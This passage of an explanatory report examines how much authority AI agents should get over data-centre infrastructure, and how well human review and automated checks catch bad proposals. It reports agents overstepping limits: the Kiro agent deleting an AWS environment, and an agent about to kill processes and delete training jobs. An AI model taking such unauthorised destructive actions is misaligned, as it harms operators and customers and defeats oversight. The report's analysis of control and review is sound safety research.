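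These errors were fairly easy to find because they stopped the AI from working or made it perform worse. A limit that is too loose causes no such problems until something goes wrong. It is also more dangerous with an AI than with a cautious operator, because software that minimises energy use will often push a setpoint to its limit.

One behaviour that Luo and colleagues count as a success shows how a limit can depend on a sensor. The AI was trying to keep the water as warm as a limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C) allowed. A chiller's own thermometer read two degrees higher than the main one, so the AI set the chiller to 47 °F, and the main thermometer then showed 45 °F. This is a good solution if the main thermometer is right. If it reads two degrees low, the water is at 47 °F and every check still passes. A second, independent thermometer would reveal the disagreement, but not which reading was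 correct.

Testing in stages can expose some bad limits before they cause harm. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a plan that starts with simulation and moves to a small physical testbed. The AI would then run in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where staff would log its decisions and compare them with those of the existing controls without carrying them out. After that, it would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode shows whether the AI would choose an extreme setting, but not how the plant would respond to it.

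### Small steps that add up

A fixed range limits how far half-degree steps can add up, but the AI can still cross the whole range of 16 °C to 20 °C in eight steps, or 40 minutes. So before approving the range, the engineer should ask whether the hall could tolerate a four-degree change that afternoon.

Steps can also combine across settings. The heat that chilled water removes is proportional to its flow multiplied by how many degrees it warms in the hall. Suppose the water always leaves at 26 °C. Raising the supply temperature from 16 °C to 20 °C cuts the warming from ten degrees to six, which leaves 60% of the cooling. Halving the flow leaves 50%. Doing both leaves only 30%, although each change is within its own limit. The successor to Google's system controlled 12 settings, and if each had only a highest and a lowest value, there would be 4,096 combinations of extremes. Separate limits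 on each setting can't rule out bad combinations, so the hall also needs a joint limit, such as a minimum rate of heat removal.

Other effects build up even when the settings return to where they started. An AI that alternately raises and lowers the water temperature by half a degree every five minutes stays within its range, but it makes 288 changes a day and may wear out valves. Starting and stopping chillers is worse. Luo and colleagues allowed each chiller to switch on or off no more than once every two hours, and used hand-written rules to decide how many should run. They did not let the AI control the order in which chillers start, because that order affects wear over weeks and the AI predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

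Two running totals would catch most slow drift and constant switching. One is the distance between the current setting and the one a person last approved, which reveals drift. The other is the sum of all movements since that approval, up and down, which reveals switching. When either total passes a threshold, the AI should stop and ask for approval. Only a person should be able to reset the totals, because otherwise the AI could keep making changes indefinitely without asking.

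### When conditions leave the expected range

Limits that were right when people set them can become wrong as sensors and equipment change. Luo and colleagues observed that temperature sensors drifted and that their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as dirt and scale build up, then recover when staff clean them. Daily retraining helps an AI adapt to such changes, but it doesn't update the limits.

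Suppose a tenant in the hall installs denser servers, and a cooling fault now heats the air by 0.6 °C a minute, four times as fast as before. The safety layer still trips at 33 °C, as it did in testing. But the air warms by another 6 °C before full cooling takes effect, and the servers shut down before it reaches 39 °C.

Sharma and Pursiainen are more concerned with events that nobody foresees than with changes engineers can foresee, such as denser servers. They argue that AI can handle variation that past data represents statistically, such as hot afternoons and failing fans, but not "systemic surprise", in which failures spread between connected systems in ways that no model predicted. A flood might cut the power, disable the network and block the road to the site within an hour. They write that an AI faced with something truly new may do nothing, fall back on brittle routines, repeat an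 earlier response or behave erratically.

Sharma and Pursiainen base their argument on research into crises and past AI failures, not on new tests of controllers. Much of the argument also applies to conventional automation. A thermostat, for example, doesn't understand floods, and the rules that take over from an AI were also written for expected conditions. People aren't reliably better. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress narrows attention and increases misjudgement, but they think people are still better at interpreting unfamiliar situations and weighing competing values.

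They therefore match oversight to the task. They require people to supervise the AI in steady operation, approve its actions before it reconfigures a system or restores a service, and take command in a crisis. An installation can switch between these arrangements as conditions change. For example, the AI in the hall could adjust the water temperature by itself on a normal day but need approval for the same adjustment after a chiller fails.

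For this to work, someone or something has to notice when conditions are no longer normal. Operators can attach conditions to the limits, so that the AI may act alone only while both chillers are available, the computing load is below a stated maximum and the thermometers agree. These conditions cover only the changes people thought to list. For the rest, Sharma and Pursiainen would accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. Air at 27 °C took about 53 minutes to reach the shutdown temperature with the old servers but takes about 13 with the new ones, so an on-call engineer who lives 20 minutes away could no longer get there in time.

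## The case for wider authority

An engineer can approve a range of water temperatures in advance, but she can't foresee every remedy a fault might require. Some people would therefore let an AI repair, reconfigure and move things without approval for each action. They disagree about how it should get that authority. One proposal is to grant it broadly and have people supervise by exception, looking only at cases that seem to be going wrong. The other is to relax the approval requirements gradually as the AI's record improves.

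### Supervision by exception

In the imaginary data hall, an AI agent with broad authority could diagnose the jammed valve, join the two water loops and send half the row's computing work to another site. The shift team would hear about it only if the air kept warming or the agent reported a problem.

O'Brien, in the Uptime Institute's report on agentic AI, describes the hoped-for benefits. An agent could combine data on servers, power and cooling, and adjust all of them continuously to improve efficiency and availability. It could also back up operators who are under stress, and reduce human error by taking over tasks when skilled staff are unavailable. More than half of the respondents to the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues have trouble finding qualified candidates.

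But O'Brien judged in February 2025 that many of the benefits "remain theoretical", and he wanted agents to escalate complex or risky steps to people. The share of operators who expect one of those benefits, a lower risk of human error, fell from 51% in 2025 to 40% in 2026.

Vendors are more confident, though they are making claims about their own products and plans, not reporting measurements. In interviews with Techzine, Rick Spencer of the software company SUSE describes infrastructure that repairs itself, and Thomas Cornely of Nutanix expects agents to obtain computing resources for their own sub-agents. *Data Center Monitoring and Optimization with Agentic AI* (Manditereza, 2026), a blog post for the software company HiveMQ, promises "machine-speed autonomous action".

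Manditereza argues for such autonomy on the grounds that power, cooling and capacity now affect one another too closely to be monitored separately. The argument has some merit, since an engineer who knows chillers well may not realise that starting one will overload a circuit, and software that tracks both systems could warn her. But it supports letting AI analyse the whole system, not necessarily letting it act. The same connections also spread the effects of a wrong action further.

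### When there is no time to ask

Some actions, such as balancing load on an electricity grid, must happen within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each one. A language-model agent is also too slow, because it typically needs seconds to work out a plan. Relays and purpose-built controllers do this work, and engineers can approve their few possible responses in advance. The need for speed, though a good reason to use fast automation, is therefore a poor argument for giving an AI broad authority.

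For a significant change, urgency justifies acting without approval only if harm would arrive before a person could decide, and if no smaller action would buy enough time. In the hall, the answers might look like this:

| Change | Time before harm | Too urgent for a person to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to a short circuit | Milliseconds | Yes, so a protective relay does it |
| Joining the water loops after a cooling fault | Minutes to an hour | Sometimes |
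| Moving computing work off an overheating row | Minutes to an hour | Sometimes, though pausing the work is usually quicker |
| Raising the shutdown temperature | Minutes | No, because the shutdown protects the servers |
| Moving the servers or the whole site | Weeks or longer | No |

Joining the loops is the hardest case. With the denser servers, the hall has only about 13 minutes before they shut down. If the extra cooling takes ten minutes to work, someone has to decide within three. The AI could first slow the servers down. Halving their heat output at least halves the rate of warming, if the remaining cooling keeps working. That gives the engineer about 17 minutes to decide, which is enough for a phone call but not for the 20-minute drive. Customers would get slower computing for a while, but the loops would stay separate while the engineer decided.

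She could also decide beforehand that the AI may open the valve if a chiller fails and the air reaches a certain temperature. The AI could then act at once on her decision.

### When there is too much to review

Large operators also have many repairs to review. Restarting a crashed program can usually wait an hour, but approving thousands of such repairs can occupy a whole department. If an operator has 100,000 servers and each needs a software repair once a month, that makes about 3,300 repairs a day. At three minutes per review, approving them would take 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

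TechTarget reports that operations teams are already getting more defects from AI-written code than they can easily handle. Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects operators to eventually want people out of the loop because people slow everything down. In a May 2026 Omdia survey of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals, 81% said they were using, testing or planning to use agents in IT operations. Far fewer appear to let AI act alone, with the figure at 28.5% in theCUBE's networking survey.

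Restarts are so frequent that there is a strong case for no longer requiring human approval for each one. That case is much weaker for major changes because there are so few of them. A site that makes 60 major changes a year and spends three hours reviewing each one uses 180 hours, little more than a month of one engineer's time.

Operators can also reduce the work of approval without giving it up. They can approve a type of repair once and let the AI repeat it, or review repairs in batches. Jonathan Lebert of the consulting firm Booz Allen told TechTarget that organisations don't need full autonomy to get real value, and that conventional software should validate and execute what agents propose. The drawback, according to Jim Frey of Omdia, is that people had to update the rules of older automation by hand, so those tools were slow to adapt. The delay to unfamiliar repairs seems acceptable,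 since those are the most likely to go wrong.

Another option is to have a second language model check the first. Atindriyo Sanyal of Galileo, which Cisco acquired in April 2026, says this doesn't scale to millions of transactions either. He has an interest in saying so, because Galileo sells smaller, cheaper checking models, but a second large model does add cost.

Small repairs can also add up to a significant change. An agent that decides an older driver prevents a certain crash might install it on all 100,000 servers overnight, and each installation would look trivial. A limit on how many servers may receive the same repair in an hour would give people time to notice. Without one, they depend on the software that flags exceptions. If one repair in 1,000 is seriously wrong, this operator has about three bad repairs a day, and a supervisor who sees only the flagged cases will miss any that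 the software fails to flag.

### Authority that an AI earns

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Its principle of human oversight calls for people to make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Agents can earn looser approval requirements by demonstrating reliability. The report recommends that developers use performance data to adjust an agent's autonomy rather than fix it at the start.

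The principle describes good practice but has no legal force, and it does not specify how much reliability is enough. It leaves the decision to people, because an agent that could relax its own requirements would not have earned wider authority.

Expanding AI's authority gradually suits this cautious industry. Dubie, in Network World, quotes the Uptime analyst Jacquie Davis as saying that many operators are "nowhere near" handing a lot of control tasks to AI. Smolaks thinks software that only gives advice can build operators' confidence in its decisions. Google's cooling system followed roughly this path. Sceptics and enthusiasts could agree on this procedure even if they expect opposite results.

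### Shadow operation

An AI can start to build a record before it has any authority. Shadow operation, which *LC-Opt* proposes for testing a cooling AI against existing controls, can also compare an AI with people:

1. The AI receives the same live readings as the operators and logs what it would do.
2. The operators, who ideally can't see its choice, act as usual.
3. Engineers compare the two and investigate the differences.
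4. If the AI's choices hold up over a period agreed in advance, the owner lets it carry out the type of action that it has shadowed.

A high rate of agreement between an AI and engineers can be misleading. If the valve between the loops should stay closed 364 days a year, an AI that would never open it agrees with the engineers on 99.7% of days. Engineers therefore need to look separately at the cases where a significant change was a serious option.

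Disagreements between the engineer and the AI are hard to judge because only one of the two choices can be carried out in the hall. If the engineer joins the loops when the AI would have waited, and the air cools, it might have cooled anyway. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same problem with a safety monitor in a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Assessors have to use a model to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the model.

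Salako and Muhammad also show mathematically that logs with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. If the hall's log recorded only "AI wrong", an assessor couldn't tell whether the AI had opened the valve needlessly or left it shut while servers overheated. A useful log would record the type of error, the readings at the time, the operating conditions and the software version.

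### How long a record has to be

Suppose an AI makes *n* decisions without a failure. If each decision is independent and has the same unknown failure rate *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the AI needs about 3,000 decisions without a failure. One failure raises that number to about 4,700.

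Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this kind of confidence means software with a failure rate worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. That is different from a 95% probability that the software is good enough, which would also depend on what people knew about it beforehand.

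The same reasoning has awkward results for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) say in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than those drivers.

A cooling controller that makes 288 decisions a day reaches 3,000 in under 11 days, but those decisions aren't independent. Two decisions five minutes apart share the same weather, computing load and sensors, so if one is sound, the next probably is too. Operators also can't learn much from 11 mild days in April about how the controller will perform in August.

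Salako and Zhao found that assuming that outcomes are independent can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic". Their model includes the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, the first outcome determines all the later ones, and 3,000 successes are no more evidence of reliability than one. The controller is somewhere between this case and independence. If all its decisions on a given day succeeded or failed together, the engineer would have to count days instead of decisions, and 3,000 days is more than eight years.

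Major changes are rarer still. A site that makes 60 a year would need 50 years to reach 3,000. After one faultless year, the upper bound on the AI's error rate for major changes would still be about 5%. That bound also holds only if the changes are alike, and joining two water loops has little in common with replacing a power supply.

The length of the wait depends heavily on the target failure rate. An owner who would accept a 1% failure rate needs 300 successes, which would take five years. Prior evidence can also shorten the wait. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough for the self-driving car if assessors were already 90% confident that it was 100 times safer than the target. Under the same assumption, the site would need about 755 successes, or twelve and a half years. But its owner would already have to be 90% confident that the AI fails in fewer than one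 major change in 100,000, and it is hard to see where that confidence would come from.

A supporter of earned authority might fairly object that no engineer has made 3,000 faultless major changes either. A site can't demonstrate a 0.1% failure rate for its staff, and if they get 5% of major changes wrong, one faultless year is some evidence that the AI is at least as good. But copies of one model probably all have the same blind spots, unlike engineers.

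### Ways to shorten the wait

Simulation is the quickest way to get more trials. An AI could make 3,000 major changes to a digital twin in a few days, including during emergencies that no owner would create on purpose. But these trials only measure how often the AI fails in the simulator. Suppose 1% of real changes involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a mislabeled valve. An AI that never failed in simulation could still fail in all of those cases, for a real failure rate of 1%, ten times the target.

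Owners could also pool their records. Fifty sites that each make 60 major changes a year would reach 3,000 in one year. Smolaks notes that cloud and colocation companies can repeat a successful project across many sites, so they could pool records internally. Pooling between companies looks less likely. Donnellan and colleagues report that the few organisations with experience of AI built for data centres are reluctant to share results with competitors.

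A record pooled across sites supports a claim about the average site. If 50 sites have an average failure rate of 0.1%, 49 of them could have no failures while the last has a failure rate of 5%. Evidence from other sites is therefore worth less than evidence from the site in question.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, estimate how much less past evidence counts when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 faultless winter trials count for about as much as 120 summer ones. After 200 faultless summer trials alone, confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% is 84%. Adding the 1,000 winter trials raises it to only 90%, and further winter trials add less and less. These numbers depend on the researchers' assumptions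 and shouldn't be applied directly to data centres.

Staged changes limit the damage a failure can do while the record is still short. Aircraft makers face a similar problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might cover only 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type makes hundreds of millions. It proposes seeking enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, then using that experience to justify the next six months with a larger one. Bishop and colleagues work out the mathematics and show that growing the fleet too fast can use up its safety margin.

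The data hall's owner could do the same. After 60 successes, the AI's failure rate might still be 5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is 23% over the next five changes and 95% over the next 60. The owner might reasonably authorise five more changes and then reassess.

An AI could also make a single change in stages, for example by moving 1% of the computing work to another site, checking the results, and then moving 10%. But the steps of one move are not independent of each other, and a receiving site that copes with 1% of the work may still overheat at 100%. Some changes, such as opening the valve between the loops, can't be staged, because opening it even a tenth of the way joins the loops.

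### Harder tasks and new models

The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues requires some reason to believe that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old. Promoting an AI from adjusting the water temperature to reconfiguring the pipes does not meet that condition, because it deliberately gives the AI more dangerous work. The owner can use the old record to decide whether the AI is worth trying on harder work, but the count of successful reconfigurations still starts at zero.

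A model update raises a similar problem, because the record belongs to the old version. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the vehicle's software fixed and leave updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite research that applies a system's record to a changed version, but it assumes there is evidence that the change was an improvement. An update to a language model can improve its average performance and still make it worse at a rare task, so a higher benchmark score isn't enough evidence.

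If a supplier replaces the model every three months, a site that makes 60 major changes a year will make only 15 with each version. Even if all 15 succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 18%. The owner can build a longer record by refusing updates, but would also keep any faults the updates would have fixed.

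## Whether human review catches bad proposals

When an AI's record is too short to show that it rarely gets major changes wrong, a site's safety depends on whoever reviews those changes. All three positions on AI authority rely on human review for at least some changes, which works only if reviewers usually recognise bad proposals. Experiments give good reason to doubt that they do.

### What a reviewer needs

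Suppose the AI in the imaginary data hall blames the warm row on a jammed valve and proposes joining the two water loops. The real cause is a failing fan, so joining the loops would end their separation without fixing the problem. To catch the mistake, the engineer needs a few minutes to investigate and enough skill to know how a jammed valve would affect the flow readings. She also needs evidence that didn't come from the AI, because its summary alone lets her check whether its reasoning is consistent but not whether the valve has jammed.

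The engineer reviewing a proposal must also be free to refuse it. In their chapter *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices in adequate time, and add that a refusal has to change the outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI's diagnosis, the system must let the doctor correct it and then use the correction. Refusing also has to be safe for the reviewer. If the engineer's manager asks her to justify refusals but never approvals, approving is the easier choice even when she has doubts.

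Review can also come too late. An engineer who first hears of a fourteen-valve sequence at the thirteenth valve has little left to decide. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies the ways people's dealings with agents go wrong, including cases where users regain control only after consequential actions have begun or finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone and need to oversee it while it works.

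### Experiments on automation bias

People can miss a problem because a machine fails to announce it (an omission error), or follow a machine's wrong instruction (a commission error). In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students using a simple flight simulator. Each student made eight flights of about eight minutes, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

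Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The average results were:

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |

When the aid was right, students with it responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for students without it. When it was silent, students with it missed 41% of events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still scored better overall because the aid was usually right. That trade-off is good for setpoints, where most mistakes have minor consequences, but poor if the few errors include a change that nobody can undo.

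On average, the students thought about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. They followed its bad instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, so telling reviewers that an AI makes mistakes probably won't be enough. But the students had little at stake and also had to handle a joystick, so their error rates aren't a reliable guide to those of plant engineers.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a task much closer to control-room work. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with faults such as leaking valves and broken sensors. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis,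 and most of those who did hadn't checked it properly.

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared manual work with three automated aids, using 56 engineering students. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the student confirmed its plan. All three improved performance and reduced workload, but automation bias appeared with each of them, even when students planned and made the repair themselves. Leaving the last step to a person therefore gives weak protection if that person starts from the AI's diagnosis.

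A second experiment suggested that people can also miss errors when they do check. Some participants saw a reading that contradicted the automated aid and discounted it, while others looked at the reading without taking it in. A log showing that an engineer opened the right graph therefore doesn't prove that she understood it.

Wrong advice from an automated aid can mislead professionals too. In a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots received advice on ice forming in flight. They made considerably more correct decisions when the advice was correct, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid at all, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. In the hall, an AI that reports low flow at one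 valve would leave the engineer freer to judge for herself than one that tells her to join the loops.

### Losing track of the process

People who only supervise a process can also lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. In a passage reproduced on the aviation blog Inner Airmanship, she warns that skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when taking over, and may overcorrect until the process swings back and forth. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary of her argument, adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

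Bainbridge was writing about manual control, but her warning about lost skills also applies to reviewers, because judging whether the joined loops will cool the row takes much of the same knowledge as running them. The security agencies' guidance on operational technology gives a similar warning.

Manzey and colleagues found that only the students who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work. Those students approved a plan and software carried it out. In theCUBE's networking survey, 60% of respondents work in roughly the same way. This arrangement saves work, but a site that uses it should have its engineers make some repairs by hand.

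People supervise automation less well when they are busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. A major fault creates these conditions. The engineer may get the AI's most important proposal of the year while silencing alarms and answering calls from tenants.

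### How people review AI agents

The largest body of data on people approving agents' actions comes from software development. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that an earlier figure was 93%, and that Anthropic described this as leading to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

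A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were sound. Let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful ones the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones she rejects by mistake. Then

approval rate = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *c*)

An auditor can hardly tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer catches harmful proposals. Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful and the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. She approves 97.1% of all proposals if she catches 90% of the harmful ones, and 98.0% if she catches none.

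Planting a harmful request is a much better test of human review. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose may do better. Anthropic also published the result while replacing manual approval with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that human review works poorly. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command that was meant to look dangerous.

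Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave reviewers more time and subtler errors. Their 36 participants each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. When they missed a defect and rated their confidence in the solution, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have flagged few of these failures.

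More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the hall, this suggests choosing a reviewer for their knowledge of chillers rather than their experience with AI agents.

People supervise differently as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of a usage study by Anthropic, reports that users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns at first and about 9% once they are experienced. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that these users approve fewer actions one by one and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic cautions that some may just be changing a default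 setting they dislike. The interruption rate has the same weakness as the approval rate, because it doesn't show whether people interrupt the right actions.

### What improves review

Reviewers would probably catch more bad proposals if they had fewer decisions to make, given how far the testers' catch rate fell over a session. It may also help to have them review whole plans rather than individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, or they may just disagree more often about how to do a job than about whether to run one command.

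Reviewers can also miss details in large decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge an agent's answers using different summaries of its work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the overall process, and they often defended a wrong answer by saying that the process looked reasonable. If the engineer approves moving half a row's computing work as one decision, she should still see which customers' work will move.

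Making the AI's reasoning easier to follow is a popular remedy, proposed for example in slides on automation failures hosted by NASA. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence. Among another 12 people, those who spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But the reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Although the sample is tiny, a site should test a clearer display before relying on it.

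The engineer could also be required to write down her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, an example of what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. This might help because most people who followed a wrong diagnosis in the control-room experiments hadn't checked it. It would also keep her in practice. But evidence from agents is lacking. Dissanayake and colleagues mention the technique without giving an effect size, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave it to future work. Because it takes time, it suits 60 major changes a year better than 288 temperatures a day.

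Planted test proposals have more support. In the experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, people who had never seen a diagnostic aid fail were more inclined to rely on its diagnoses without checking them properly. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from three tasks, participants fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain some of the increase. Alertness also seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they support frequent, unannounced tests over an annual training day.

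AI-assisted review has the largest measured effect. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers saw, and didn't get worse as sessions went on. Inside the company, it also stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running software and delete training jobs on hundreds of processors. But the comparison with the testers doesn't count harmless commands that the check blocked, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

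Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This seems sensible, because an automated check that recognises a mass deletion may not flag a valid but dangerous command to open a valve.

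Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if reviewers made their mistakes independently. Two engineers who each catch half of the bad proposals would together catch 75% if their misses were independent, but only 50% if they read the same misleading summary and missed the same things. In Anthropic's data, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands. Testers would have caught about 16 of those if their misses had been unrelated to the software's, but they caught six. A second reviewer helps most when she has different information, for example because she is a technician who can go and look at the fan.

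### What weak review is still good for

Review has some value even if it catches few errors. An attacker or an impatient colleague who tries to get a bad change through risks being noticed. Approval also creates a record of what the AI proposed, who agreed and when. Such records are often missing. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports that 11 of 25 technology and security leaders admitted they could not fully reconstruct what agents had done across their systems.

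Liu and Xu add that human control gives investigators a basis for assigning responsibility. That argument is weaker when the reviewer had no realistic chance of catching the error. An engineer who signs 300 proposals in a shift is on record as approving all of them, but the site hasn't given her time to judge any. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that poor review displays create an illusion of accountability.

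Holding people accountable may not improve their checking either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios with automation failures in an airline-style cockpit, and telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared, which is a good reason to log what reviewers see instead of asking them afterwards.

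Weak review can also pay for itself if errors are expensive enough. With a catch rate of 13.6% and the earlier assumptions of $50 per review and one seriously bad proposal in 1,000, review breaks even when a bad change costs about $368,000.

### Measuring the catch rate

Many organisations rely on reviewers without knowing how good they are. Faye describes a survey of 25 leaders, of whom 19 had agents in production. None of the 19 allowed high-risk actions without human involvement, but only four of the 25 had tested an AI incident scenario.

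Measuring the share of harmful infrastructure proposals that reviewers catch under a realistic workload would settle the matter. Engineers from outside the shift could write plausible but harmful proposals, such as joining the loops to fix a failing fan, and slip them into the normal queue. The control system would have to block these changes even if the reviewer approved them. The site would count how many of them she refused and how many sound proposals she refused by mistake. It could then compare her results with those of an automated check, and with those of the reviewer and the check combined.

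If reviewers catch about half of bad proposals, planting 100 bad ones as a test would give an estimate of the catch rate accurate to within about ten percentage points. A site that makes 60 major changes a year and adds six planted proposals would need almost 17 years to reach 100, but 50 such sites together would need only four months. About one proposal in eleven would still be a plant. Reviewers would probably be more alert than when one in 1,000 is bad, so the measured catch rate would be higher than the real one.

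## Whether AI agents judge large changes well and stay within their authority

If reviewers miss many bad proposals, it matters how often an AI makes them. An AI agent can get a large change wrong by choosing badly among the actions people allow, or by taking an action they don't allow. Suppose the chief engineer of the imaginary data hall lets an agent join the two water loops whenever a row overheats. If the agent joins them when the real fault is a failing fan, it has judged badly. If she had instead told it to ask first and it joined them without asking, it would have exceeded its authority, even if joining them was the right remedy.

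A more capable agent should make fewer bad choices, but it won't necessarily stay within its authority any better. Bad judgment and overstepping authority can also be hard to tell apart in practice, because software permissions often allow more than the people who set them intended.

### A deleted environment at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.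 Employees also said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The region was in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It denies the newspaper's claim that AI tools were involved in a second AWS incident. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

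The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon explains why the change could go through, while the newspaper's sources describe who chose it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did delete it, both accounts can be true, because Kiro could have made a bad choice that the permissions allowed.

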